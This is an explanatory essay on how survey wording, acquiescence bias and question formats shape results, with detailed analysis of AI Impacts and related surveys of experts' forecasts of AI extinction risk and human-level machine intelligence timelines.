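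A small calculation shows how automatic agreement affects a percentage. Suppose 30% of a group believe a statement, 10% of the group agree with anything they read, and those 10% are otherwise like everyone else. With *p* for the share who believe the statement and *a* for the share who agree automatically:

reported agreement = a + (1 − a) × p = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 37%

The error is largest for rare beliefs.

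| Share who believe the statement | Reported, if 10% agree automatically | Reported, if 20% agree automatically |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | 24% |
| 10% | 19% | 28% |
| 30% | 37% | 44% |
| 50% | 55% | 60% |
| 80% | 82% | 84% |

If 10% of respondents automatically agree with a statement, a view held by 5% appears almost three times as common as it is, while a view held by 80% appears only slightly more common. This matters for AI surveys because their alarming statements are often minority views.

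Researchers can estimate *a*, the rate of automatic agreement, by giving the opposite statement to a second random group. In the example, 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.70 = 73% would agree with the opposite statement. Agreement with the two statements then adds up to 110%, and the excess over 100% is *a*. For the crime statements the total is 117%, so the estimate of *a* is 17%, and the estimated share who really blame individuals more is (0.60 − 0.17) ÷ 0.83, or about 52%. The method assumes that nobody disagrees automatically and that each person's real view matches exactly one of the two statements. People who blame individuals and social conditions equally should disagree with both, which lowers the total and makes the estimate of *a* too low.

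Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, applied the same idea in surveys in the United States and China between 2016 and 2021. They gave random groups yes–no questions worded in opposite directions. For some beliefs, the usual wording inflated the estimate by about half. By the formula above, 10% automatic agreement would have that effect on a belief that 17% of people hold, raising the estimate to 25%. Hill told IGCC, a University of California research institute on global conflict, that published estimates of support for political violence might also be too high.

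Offering only yes and no may be part of the problem. In *Continuous and binary sets of responses differ in the field*, people limited to yes or no gave 36.8% more "yes" answers to negatively worded questions than people who answered on a continuous scale.

### Agreement scales against item-specific scales

Item-specific formats avoid acquiescence, and they can also distinguish between people who disagree with a statement for opposite reasons. In *Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions*, Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues (2021) discuss the item "non-adherence is mostly due to people being careless", which is about why patients don't take their medicines. They point out that one respondent may disagree because they think carelessness has nothing to do with non-adherence, and another because they think it explains a great deal of non-adherence but not most. Asking how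 much non-adherence is due to carelessness, from "not at all" to "a great deal", separates these two respondents.

The most extensive comparison comes from the European Social Survey. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, report four experiments in which people answered questions about the same opinions twice, in different formats, about an hour apart. Random groups received different second versions. The analysis treats each answer as a mixture of three things: the person's opinion, a habit of using that type of scale in a certain way, and random error. It then calculates the following:

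- reliability is the share of the variation in answers that isn't random
- validity is the share of that non-random variation that comes from opinion and not from habit
- quality is reliability × validity, the share of all variation that comes from opinion

When people rated their agreement that doctors "usually" discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, reliability was 0.59 and validity 0.62, giving a quality of 0.37, the product of the two. Quality was 0.74 when people instead said how often doctors do this, on a scale from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always".

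| Subject | Countries | Quality, item-specific | Quality, agree–disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether doctors discuss treatment with patients | 14 | 0.74 | 0.20 to 0.37 |
| Variety, security and safety of one's own job | 10 | 0.76 to 0.82 | 0.58 to 0.64 |
| Admitting immigrants | 23 | 0.76 to 0.89 | 0.44 to 0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76 to 0.81 | 0.21 to 0.47 |

In the job experiment, the statements came with a scale from "not at all true" to "very true" instead of an agreement scale, and the gap was smaller.

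Differences of this size matter a great deal in studies of how opinions are related. If two opinions have a true correlation of 0.6, their measured correlation will be about 0.44 when each is measured with a quality of 0.74, and only 0.22 when each is measured with a quality of 0.37. Any shared habit of answering would push these figures back up. But quality doesn't measure how far off a percentage or median is, and those are the figures newspapers quote from AI surveys. A low-quality item can still give roughly the right average if the errors cancel out.

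Two popular fixes for agree–disagree questions did badly in the same experiments. Adding answer options made the scales worse. For questions on the effects of immigration, quality fell from 0.44–0.47 with five points to 0.21–0.32 with eleven. Mixing positive and negative statements, which is meant to cancel out automatic agreement, also had problems. The statement that doctors "rarely" discuss treatment was less reliable (0.46) than the version with "usually" (0.59). Mixing also places people who agree with everything in the middle of the scale, where there's no reason to think they belong.

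The experiment on admitting immigrants may exaggerate the gap. Its item-specific question asked whether to admit many, some, a few or none, while the agree–disagree statements said the country should allow "more". Someone content with present numbers could answer "some" and still disagree with all three statements. The analysis would attribute part of that disagreement to how the person habitually uses the scale, although it is a real opinion about a different question.

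### How large is the problem?

Dykema and colleagues found 20 experiments that directly compared agree–disagree questions with item-specific questions. Three found higher validity for item-specific questions, none found it for agree–disagree questions, and six found no consistent difference. Five found higher reliability for item-specific questions, two found it for agree–disagree questions, and two favoured neither format. Four found more acquiescence in agree–disagree questions, and another four found no difference or an inconsistent one.

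The American National Election Study rewrote some of its agree–disagree questions to avoid acquiescence. Lelkes and Weiss (2015) compared the two formats in *Much ado about acquiescence* and found no gain in reliability or validity from the change.

The results may conflict because the two versions in an experiment usually differ in more than format. The agree–disagree version often lists its options from high to low and the item-specific version from low to high, and often only one of the scales has a neutral midpoint. It also matters whether questions appear alone or in a group. A single agree–disagree question seems to take more effort than an item-specific one, but in a long grid people learn the pattern and need less effort. Item-specific questions in a group tend to have different answer options, which slows people down and may either tire them or keep them thinking.

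Counting studies also gives a small experiment the same weight as one run in 23 countries, even though a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. On balance, the case for item-specific questions is good. No study in the review found higher validity for agree–disagree questions, and when item-specific questions didn't do better, the two formats usually tied. How much a survey gains by switching is much less certain, and researchers shouldn't apply a correction factor from a survey about doctors to a survey about AI.

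Agree–disagree items also tend to be compound, because it is easy to add another clause to a statement. Dykema and colleagues analyze an item from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, which states that employers should make "special efforts" to recruit and promote qualified women because of past discrimination. The item combines a claim about history, a view about who should remedy it, and a particular remedy. The agreement scale hides this problem, which becomes clear when someone tries to rewrite the item as an item-specific question. They have to decide whether the answer options should describe how special the efforts should be, how much effort employers should make, or how often they should make it.

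### Loaded words

In 1940 the American pollster Donald Rugg asked one sample whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and another whether it should allow them. Among those who gave an opinion, 54% would forbid the speeches but 75% would not allow them. The choice of verb made a difference of 21 percentage points, even though forbidding and not allowing have the same legal effect. Schuman and Presser found the gap again in the 1970s.

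One explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsh and "allow" sounds like an endorsement, so people with mild views say no to both. Bregje Holleman, who later pooled many of these experiments, concluded that the two verbs measure the same attitude but put the cutoff for answering "yes" in different places. If that's right, the verb acts like a severity threshold. Fewer AI researchers will say that governments should "ban" a type of system than will say that governments should not "permit" it, and neither figure is the true level of opposition.

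The best-known example comes from the General Social Survey. In the mid-1980s, it asked some randomly chosen respondents whether the country spent too little, too much or about the right amount on "welfare", and asked others the same question about "assistance to the poor". Each year between 20% and 25% said the country spent too little on welfare, while between 63% and 65% said it spent too little on assistance to the poor. Tom Smith reported the result in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987), and Kenneth Rasinski extended the analysis in 1989. Rasinski found smaller effects for other pairs of wordings, such as more support for "halting the rising crime rate" than for "law enforcement".

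The 40-point gap between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" may not all be a framing effect, because the two phrases don't mean quite the same thing. For many Americans, "welfare" meant particular cash programmes with a reputation for waste, while "assistance to the poor" could include food, housing and medical care. Someone could want less of the first and more of the second without contradiction. Similarly, "halting the rising crime rate" presupposes that crime is rising and describes a successful outcome, while "law enforcement" describes an activity. The experiments measure the combined effect of such differences and can't separate the effect of emotion from that of meaning.

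In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022), Markus Langer and colleagues varied the name of a system that makes or supports decisions, in two studies with 397 and 622 lay participants. The name changed how complex people thought the system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. AI researchers who know that two names refer to the same system have less reason to judge it differently. But survey items seldom describe a system in enough detail for them to be sure, so they have to infer from the name what sort of system the question is about.

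### Does expertise protect people?

A 1996 analysis by Sowmya Narayan and Krosnick, based on Schuman and Presser's experiments, found that less educated respondents were more prone to some wording effects, including acquiescence, but not to all. Dykema and colleagues also describe acquiescence as a problem mainly among people with less education. Since most AI researchers have advanced degrees, the 17% rate from the crime statements is probably too high for them.

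A recent result seemed to contradict this. In Hill and Roberts's data, once a coding error was corrected, people with postgraduate degrees appeared to be the most prone to acquiescence. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, a reanalysis with two new surveys, traced the pattern to inattentive and fraudulent respondents on the original survey platform. The pattern disappeared in a larger and better panel. People who click through a survey for money may claim degrees they don't have, and attention checks didn't catch all of them. Such respondents are less of a problem for surveys that invite named researchers by email, though a busy professor might still click "agree" on every question.

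Krosnick and Schuman (1988) found in national surveys that people who felt strongly about an issue, or were certain of their view, were mostly about as sensitive to wording as everyone else. The main exception was that people with weaker views were more likely to choose a middle option when the survey offered one. Many scholars have presumed instead that wording matters most when attitudes are weak, as Bassili and Krosnick (2000) note in *Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects*. Hill told IGCC that strong liberals and conservatives had shown more acquiescence than independents, which surprised both researchers. That finding is less secure if it rests on the same poor panel as the finding about postgraduates.

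Loaded and framed descriptions are harder to resist, even for specialists. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked physicians to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery carries more risk at the start. When the physicians read that 90% of patients survive the first month after surgery, 84% chose it, but only 50% did when they read that 10% die in that month. The two descriptions are equivalent, so the difference is a framing effect in the strict sense.

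In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other academics a choice between two responses to an epidemic, describing the outcomes either as lives saved or as deaths. The description affected the philosophers' choices as much as the other academics'. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who were familiar with this type of puzzle, had held a stable opinion beforehand, or claimed expertise on the very issue. Requiring participants to pause and reflect didn't reduce it either.

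These studies tested choices and moral judgements, not probabilities. But in the earlier experiments on unpacking, attorneys and decision analysts gave probabilities in their own fields, and their answers still changed with how the question divided up the possibilities. Experts are probably less prone to automatic agreement than the public. There's little reason to think they are immune to emotive wording, and AI researchers may be particularly sensitive to words such as "extinction" that have become associated with one side of a dispute within the field.

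### Forecasts of unprecedented events

The effect sizes above don't transfer to forecasts. A gap of 17 or 40 percentage points is possible when opinion is divided near the middle of the scale, but it can't be added to or subtracted from a median forecast of 5%. The correction for automatic agreement doesn't transfer either, because it counts people who agree with two opposite statements, and someone who types a number hasn't agreed with anything. A researcher could ask half the sample for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe and the other half for the chance that it doesn't. But if the averages didn't add up to 100%, there would be several possible explanations, including that the two questions may bring different reasons to mind.

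Split-ballot experiments can show that wording affects experts' forecasts of AI risk without showing which wording is better. When Hill and Roberts ask about a political fact, they can compare responses with the correct answer, and when psychologists ask people whether they are talkative, respondents can draw on a lifetime of knowing themselves. But if AI researchers form their view of human extinction during the survey, two wordings may produce two estimates, and the researchers would have no earlier opinion that either wording could distort.

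Asking twice doesn't solve this. Saris and colleagues rely on people forgetting their first answer within the hour, but someone who has just invented a figure of 5% may well remember it and so look reliable. One item in their experiment on doctors asked whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients, which respondents had little means of answering. The quality of the item-specific version fell to 0.21, while the version asking for agreement that doctors "usually" do so reached 0.48. Saris and colleagues think the respondents didn't know what doctors do.

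## Randomised wording comparisons within surveys about AI

AI Impacts has run split-ballot experiments on AI researchers. In its 2023 survey, random groups received different wordings of several questions, including the one that produced the widely quoted 5% figure. Some wordings describe the same event differently. Others change the cause, date or definition, so the answers may reasonably differ, though often only one direction of difference is logically consistent.

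### Three questions about extinction

Near the end of the questionnaire, each respondent gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts randomly varied the cause and the period in the question. The journal paper by Grace and colleagues has the same medians, group sizes and shares as their January 2024 preprint, but it shows the means only in a bar chart, so the exact means below come from the preprint.

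| Cause and period named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The general question covers any way that advances in AI could end humanity, including deliberate misuse, wars fought with AI and anything else that could happen while people remain in control. The control question covers only cases where humanity ends because people fail to control advanced AI. Its answers should therefore have been lower, or equal if respondents thought that every such outcome would involve a loss of control, but they were higher.

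Two random groups never have exactly the same average, so the gap of 3.2 percentage points might be luck. The preprint gives the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the mean, as 23 points for the general question and 26 for the control question. That is enough for a test:

standard error of the gap = √(23² ÷ 1,321 + 26² ÷ 661) ≈ 1.2 points

The gap is about 2.7 standard errors. If the wording made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would turn up about 7 times in 1,000. The three questions allow three comparisons, and a strict correction for this raises the figure to about 2 in 100. In the 2022 survey, 149 researchers gave a mean answer of 15.7% to the general question, and 162 gave a mean answer of 20.5% to the control question. These groups are too small to be strong evidence by themselves, but pooling the two years gives a gap of about 3.5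 points with a standard error of 1.1, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

The effect is modest, though. Naming loss of control raised the AI researchers' mean by a fifth, while adding an invasion of Poland more than tripled the average among the forecasters in Istanbul. The median exaggerates the effect because respondents tend to answer 5% or 10% and rarely anything in between. For the general question, half of the answers were 5% or lower and 47% were 10% or higher, so at most about 3% fell in between. A shift of about four percentage points in the share answering 10% or more was therefore enough to double the median. That shift has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so it would not be convincing without the rise in the mean.

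There are at least three ways to explain the higher answers. One is the conjunction fallacy, since loss of control gives respondents a story about how the disaster happens. Another is that some respondents read the question as asking how likely extinction or disempowerment is if people can't control advanced AI, and a higher number is coherent on that reading. The third is that losing control of the most powerful systems on Earth already sounds like a form of disempowerment, so the control question may have led people to count milder outcomes than they otherwise would have. The survey data can't separate these explanations, because all three predict the same shift.

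Answers were lower with the 100-year limit, as they should be, since the risk within a century can't exceed the total risk. The means differ by 1.8 points, which could be chance, but the share answering 10% or more fell from 47% to 41%, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. Taken at face value, the means imply that researchers place roughly nine-tenths of the risk within the next century. But many of them may have barely taken the limit into account, and a version with a ten-year limit would help to show whether they did.

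In its FAQ, AI Impacts uses the narrower questions to support the broad one, arguing that people who give 5% to a catastrophe within 100 years, or to one particular kind, must give at least 5% to any such catastrophe at any time. This holds for a person who never rates a narrower event as more likely than a broader one that includes it, but the control question shows that the groups' answers don't follow that rule. The headline figure doesn't depend on this argument, because the general question itself had a median of 5%.

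### What the 5% covers

All three questions have the same outcome, which joins extinction and disempowerment with "or". AI Impacts didn't ask about the two separately, so a respondent who answered 5% could put the chance of extinction anywhere from zero to 5%.

The word "similarly" makes the meaning of the second part depend on the respondent too. Someone who thinks nothing short of extinction is similarly permanent will in effect answer a question about extinction alone, while someone else may count much milder outcomes. Their estimates can therefore differ even if they agree about what will happen, or match even if they disagree.

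AI Impacts chose the broad wording to include scenarios that amount to the end of humanity even if some people survive. It acknowledges that it does not know how much of the risk respondents reported is literal extinction. It suspects the share is low, since some respondents commented on other outcomes and AI researchers often seem more worried about those outcomes. It also warns that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead, particularly if extinction and disempowerment bring different causes to mind.

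The shortening begins in the paper itself, where Grace and colleagues present these answers under the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?", although their abstract uses the more careful phrase "outcomes as bad as human extinction". Journalists went further. According to Scientific American, the headlines of early January 2024 were all variations on a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. These headlines left out disempowerment and presented the median of a very wide spread of answers as the view of researchers as a group.

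Other surveys can't fill the gap. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, on a question that didn't mention disempowerment. AI Impacts found 5% for the next 100 years, on a question that did. But the tournament also had different participants, a different setting and much more discussion, so the wording may explain all of the difference or none of it.

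### "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"

Every respondent had already seen a different question that mentioned extinction earlier in the questionnaire. AI Impacts told them to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity: "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), "on balance good", neutral, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

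In 2023, 2,704 people answered. The median probability they gave the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of them gave it at least 10%.

The label gives extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome but doesn't specify how much less than extinction would also count, so respondents must decide for themselves whether a lasting worldwide dictatorship is extremely bad or only bad on balance. The examples at the two ends also differ in how extreme they are. Many countries have been through something that could pass for rapid growth in human flourishing, while extinction is about as far as the bad end can go. The medians of 10% for "extremely good" and 5% for "extremely bad" therefore don't compare outcomes equally far from neutral. The preprint's abstract referred to "extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction". Grace and colleagues improved this in the journal version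 by cutting "such as human extinction" when reporting the same figure.

They also observe that answers to this item are close to those on the extinction questions, and take this as a hint that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents had in mind were extinction or something similar. The medians are close, but the mean is 9% here and 16.2% for the general extinction question, even though "extremely bad" should be the wider category. A few respondents may have had good reasons for giving extinction a higher probability. AI could destroy humanity before HLMI exists, and someone might consider permanent disempowerment tolerable if the machines govern well. These views are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

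Partition dependence offers another explanation. The item on long-run value has five boxes, so its ignorance prior is 20%, while a single question about whether something happens has a prior of 50%. With the formula used earlier, where w is the weight of the even split:

9% = (1 − w) × belief + w × 20%

16.2% = (1 − w) × belief + w × 50%

The solution is w = 0.24 and a belief of about 5.5%. That is nearly the same weight as the decision analysts gave the even split when forecasting the size of their own society. But the same calculation gives w = 0.06 for 2022, when the means were 14% and 15.7%. There is no reason for the pull of an even split to quadruple in fourteen months, so it can't be the full explanation.

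Between the two surveys, the mean for "extremely bad" fell by about a third, while the mean for the general extinction question hardly moved. The order of the questions may be part of the reason. The 2023 questionnaire was the first to include the eleven ratings of concern, and, according to AI Impacts, half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. Thinking about ordinary harms first may have led people to move probability from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad". This is only a guess, but anyone could check it against the anonymised data AI Impacts has published.

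Medians can differ even when the wording is identical. When Baobao Zhang and colleagues gave machine-learning researchers the same five options in 2019, the median for "extremely bad" was 2%, compared with 5% in the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023.

### All tasks and all occupations

The largest difference in the AI Impacts surveys is in the forecast dates. In 2023, 1,714 researchers forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, would be feasible. Another 774 forecast the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

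An occupation is a set of tasks, or perhaps one large task. The definition of full automation even describes machines that could "carry out the task" of any occupation. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so the predicted date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks. It was 69 years later in 2023, and more than sixty years later in 2016 and 2022. In 2023, the group asked about tasks put a 10% chance 4 years away and a 50% chance 24 years away. The group asked about occupations put them 14 and 93 years away, between three and four times as far off.

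AI Impacts changed more than one word between the two questions, so it would be wrong to call the whole gap in forecasts a framing effect. Grace and colleagues name two other differences. Only the people forecasting HLMI were asked to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people forecasting full automation had first predicted dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues add that people may have interpreted the questions differently. They may include physical work when they think of an occupation but not a task. They may also have thought of the date when employers adopt the machines, although AI Impacts had asked them to consider only what is feasible.

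The request to name one of the last occupations looks like a strong candidate explanation for the gap. Respondents have to think of the hardest case and estimate its date just before they forecast all occupations together. The HLMI group got no such request. Disruption to science seems a less likely explanation, since respondents would have to expect a great deal of it to add seven decades. AI Impacts could test this by crossing the two definitions with the two introductions, so that some people forecast all occupations without any preliminary questions and others forecast all tasks after naming the most difficult one.

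The same survey yields a third estimate, from questions about the past. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the progress needed for human-level performance had occurred in that time. Extrapolating linearly from their answers gives a median of 19 years. This is much closer to the forecast for tasks than to the one for occupations, although human-level performance in a single area is a far weaker condition than the one in either forecast.

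### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

Half of the respondents received timing questions with fixed years, and gave the chance that something would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (10, 20 and 40 for HLMI). The other half received fixed probabilities, and gave the number of years until the chance would be 10%, 50% and 90%. Each respondent kept the same format throughout the survey.

The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats both ask for points on the curve that shows how the probability of an event rises over time. A person who expects a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 20 years can say so in either format. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first AI Impacts survey, calls the formats logically equivalent apart from sampling different points on the curve, but reports that respondents didn't treat them as equivalent in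 any of the forecasting questions or in the pilot studies. In 2023, the fixed-years group put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, and the fixed-probabilities group put it 17 years away.

This is the clearest framing effect in the surveys. Both groups were asked about the same event with the same definition, and the groups were random and large (837 and 875 people). Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight both equally. The well-known date of 2047 therefore combines a date of about 2057 from one format with about 2040 from the other. The forecast moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, which is less than the gap between the formats. But the difference in format doesn't explain that shift, because both surveys mixed the formats in the same way.

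Fixed years may lead to later dates because some people seem to have misunderstood them. AI Impacts wants the total chance by each date, which cannot fall over time. In the 2023 data, Grace and colleagues excluded 555 answers from 206 people because the probabilities did fall. They also excluded 117 answers in which the probabilities added up to 100%, from people who had given falling probabilities on another question. In both cases, people probably gave the chance for each period separately.

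Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving in the first ten years, a 30% chance in the next ten, and a 60% chance in the twenty years after that. The correct cumulative entries are 10, 40 and 100. If the researcher enters 10, 30 and 60 instead, the numbers still rise as they should, so the mistake is hard to see. Linear interpolation then puts the 50% date about 33 years away instead of about 23. AI Impacts would catch this answer only if the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. The number of such answers that remain is unknown, and they may explain only a small part of the gap, but they do shift the results in the direction of the gap.

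How the 50% date is calculated also adds some uncertainty. Respondents given fixed probabilities state the date themselves. For those given fixed years, AI Impacts has to read it off a curve fitted to three answers. If a respondent's probability is still below 50% at 40 years, the date depends on the shape of the curve beyond the last point.

A later survey of AI researchers and the public, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), again gave each respondent one format or the other. It added instructions explaining what percentages mean, including that 0% means something will certainly never happen. This removes one ambiguity, because respondents who think the chance is one in a million now know that 0 is too low. The instructions alone don't prevent respondents from confusing the chance that something happens by a date with the chance that it happens during a particular period.

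Besides HLMI, respondents forecast when AI would reach 39 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry as fast as a shop assistant or finding and repairing a security flaw without help. As AI reaches each one, researchers can compare the date with the forecasts from both formats to see which format was more accurate.

### An extra example that changed nothing

Some changes of wording do not matter. AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, which it defined as research aimed mainly at minimising AI's risks rather than improving its capabilities. All respondents saw four examples, including research on long-term existential risks and policy research on public benefits. In 2023, a random half also saw a fifth example, finding and reducing biases in AI models.

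Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the wordings among 1,329 respondents, although the fifth example concerns a present harm and appeals to people with little interest in existential risk. The averages were 0.03 standard deviations apart, and with a sample of that size the true difference is probably below about 0.15 standard deviations in either direction. Overall, 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have higher priority.

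The null result is reassuring, but the experiment tested only the effect of adding one example. Both groups saw the same general definition, which already covered work on bias. Many AI researchers would have thought of bias unprompted, and naming familiar cases often has little effect. The average could also stay the same if the new example attracted some people and put off others. Comparing "AI safety research" with "research on making AI fair and reliable" would have been a harder test.

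### Percentages and one-in-X odds

The most dramatic result comes from members of the public. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 89 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, reports that it also put some of the questions to college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States.

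Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023 that when 912 graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first read ten examples of chances, such as 1 in 2 for tails in a coin toss, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They then gave their own estimate by filling in the X in "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million.

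Both of those figures refer to extinction from any cause. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Later accounts tend to present the whole result as one about AI risk, which matters little here because the medians fell by similar factors, 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for extinction caused by AI.

| Event by 2100 | Median in percent | Median as odds |
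|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The event stayed the same, so this is a very large framing effect. It wasn't a split-ballot experiment, though, since people from one sample answered at two different times. Karger and colleagues also changed the examples and the answer format together. The examples may explain most of the difference. An answer of 1 in 15 million is close to the odds respondents had just read for a newborn becoming president, and a list that ended with the chance of a car accident might have led to very different answers. The percentage format may also have raised the original answers, because few people think of typing 0.00001 into a box marked "%". Neither median is good evidence of what the graduates believed, since most of them had probably never thought about the matter in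 numbers.

It is not known whether the same would happen to AI researchers, and the answer matters for interpreting their 5%. Grace and colleagues expect expertise and mathematical training to offer some protection. In the October 2025 FAQ, AI Impacts adds that it knew of only one case in which the effect had appeared. It also argues that if examples of rare events regularly produced tiny numbers, people who have thought a lot about AI risk, and so have met many such examples, should give lower answers than others, but they give somewhat higher ones. The median on the extinction questions was 9% among those who had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a lot of thought or more, and 5% among those who had given them little or very little.

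This last argument is weaker than it looks, because people who find AI dangerous are more likely to think about it in the first place, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere. Experts may plausibly be less affected, but the effect on them could still be large. If it were thousands of times smaller than the effect on the graduates and cut AI researchers' answers only by a factor of a hundred, a median of 5% would become 0.05%. Giving the two formats to random halves of an expert sample would add little to a survey's cost, and it would tell us more about what the 5% means than adding another thousand respondents would.

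### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

A more basic complaint, which these comparisons can't resolve, is that AI Impacts asks the wrong questions. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in 2023, told Scientific American that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He pointed out that some require respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every AI researcher accepts, and said that almost any answer to those could be used to support an alarming conclusion. In his view, the survey is about how much to worry, but policy requires a careful analysis of particular risks.

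The objection about HLMI applies to the item on long-run value but not to the extinction questions, which mention only future AI advances. Asking people to assume something isn't unfair in itself. A researcher who gives HLMI a 20% chance of ever existing can still say that, if it did exist, it would have a 10% chance of being extremely bad. That researcher would then put the chance that HLMI arrives and turns out extremely badly at 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. Quoting the 10% without the assumption overstates the researcher's estimate, and this is an easy mistake to make with the item on long-run value.

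Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it "emphasizes baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying the mechanism, what the AI could do, or when this would happen. His complaint about clarity is reasonable, but the control question does specify a mechanism, and it produced the highest answers of the three. Making the questions more specific, as van Erven wants, could therefore well make the results more alarming.

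Katja Grace replies that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. AI Impacts adds that people had often claimed nobody working in AI was worried, and that the survey shows this to be false. The reply justifies asking about extinction, but it doesn't show that these wordings are neutral, and a probability question has no obviously neutral form. Respondents who don't accept that the danger is real can answer 0, but including the question suggests that the answer should be higher. AI Impacts could in principle test this part of Dietterich's objection by asking one random group about the end of humanity from AI alone and another about a list of causes that includes AI, then checking whether the figure for AI is lower in the second group.

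### The same question in front of a Harvard audience

Measuring the effect of a question's wording requires random assignment, because different groups can give very different answers to the same question. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put the AI Impacts general extinction question to people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares, the speaker, co-wrote. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both questionnaires was between 40% and 60%. The AI researchers' median had been 5%.

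Almost everything else about the two surveys differed. Kestin and Soares added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which makes the answer a conditional probability and rules out rescue by governments. They replaced the empty box with seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Their audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the survey of researchers. Kestin and Soares list all these differences and don't claim to know how much each contributed.

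The seven ranges may not have measured the audience's beliefs well. Half of the AI researchers had answered 5% or less, and on the Harvard scale most of that half would have had to choose the same option, "very unlikely or impossible", as people who see no danger at all. The middle option was 40% to 60%, and the average of the seven midpoints is 50%. The audience's mean before the talk was 50.5%. They may have believed the risk was about one half, but random answers would have produced nearly the same mean.

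The before-and-after comparison avoids these problems because the same people answered the same questions twice. Their mean rose to 56.9% after the talk. Wording can't explain the change, although there was no comparison group that skipped the talk, and some people may have felt they ought to report more concern after hearing it.

Responses to the same wording can vary a lot between audiences. Kestin and Soares also asked in their study whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier surveys that used the statement.

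## Agree–disagree and forced-choice statements put to experts

The percentage of experts who agree with a statement includes everyone who could accept the whole sentence, for whatever reason, so it isn't necessarily easier to interpret than a median probability. In the best-known example from AI researchers, 36% of respondents to the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey agreed with a statement about a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war.

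### A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war

Michael and colleagues put five claims into one sentence.

| Part of the statement | What a respondent has to decide |
|---|---|
| "It is plausible that", followed by "could" | Is a chance of one in a thousand plausible, or does it take one in five? |
| "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" | Does software decide anything? If a terrorist uses AI to design a virus, whose decision was it? |
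| "cause a catastrophe" | Must AI be the main cause, or is one cause among several enough? |
| "this century" | Could it happen in the 78 years after the survey? |
| "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" | How bad would a nuclear war be? |

The severity threshold is imprecise. A respondent who thinks only of the explosions may have a few hundred million deaths in mind, but Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. A nuclear war started by a faulty AI warning system would also meet the threshold.

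Respondents who reject any part of the statement should disagree with the whole statement. The 64% who disagreed may therefore include people who expect AI to kill a million people, people who expect criminals to cause a far larger disaster using AI, and people who expect no disaster at all.

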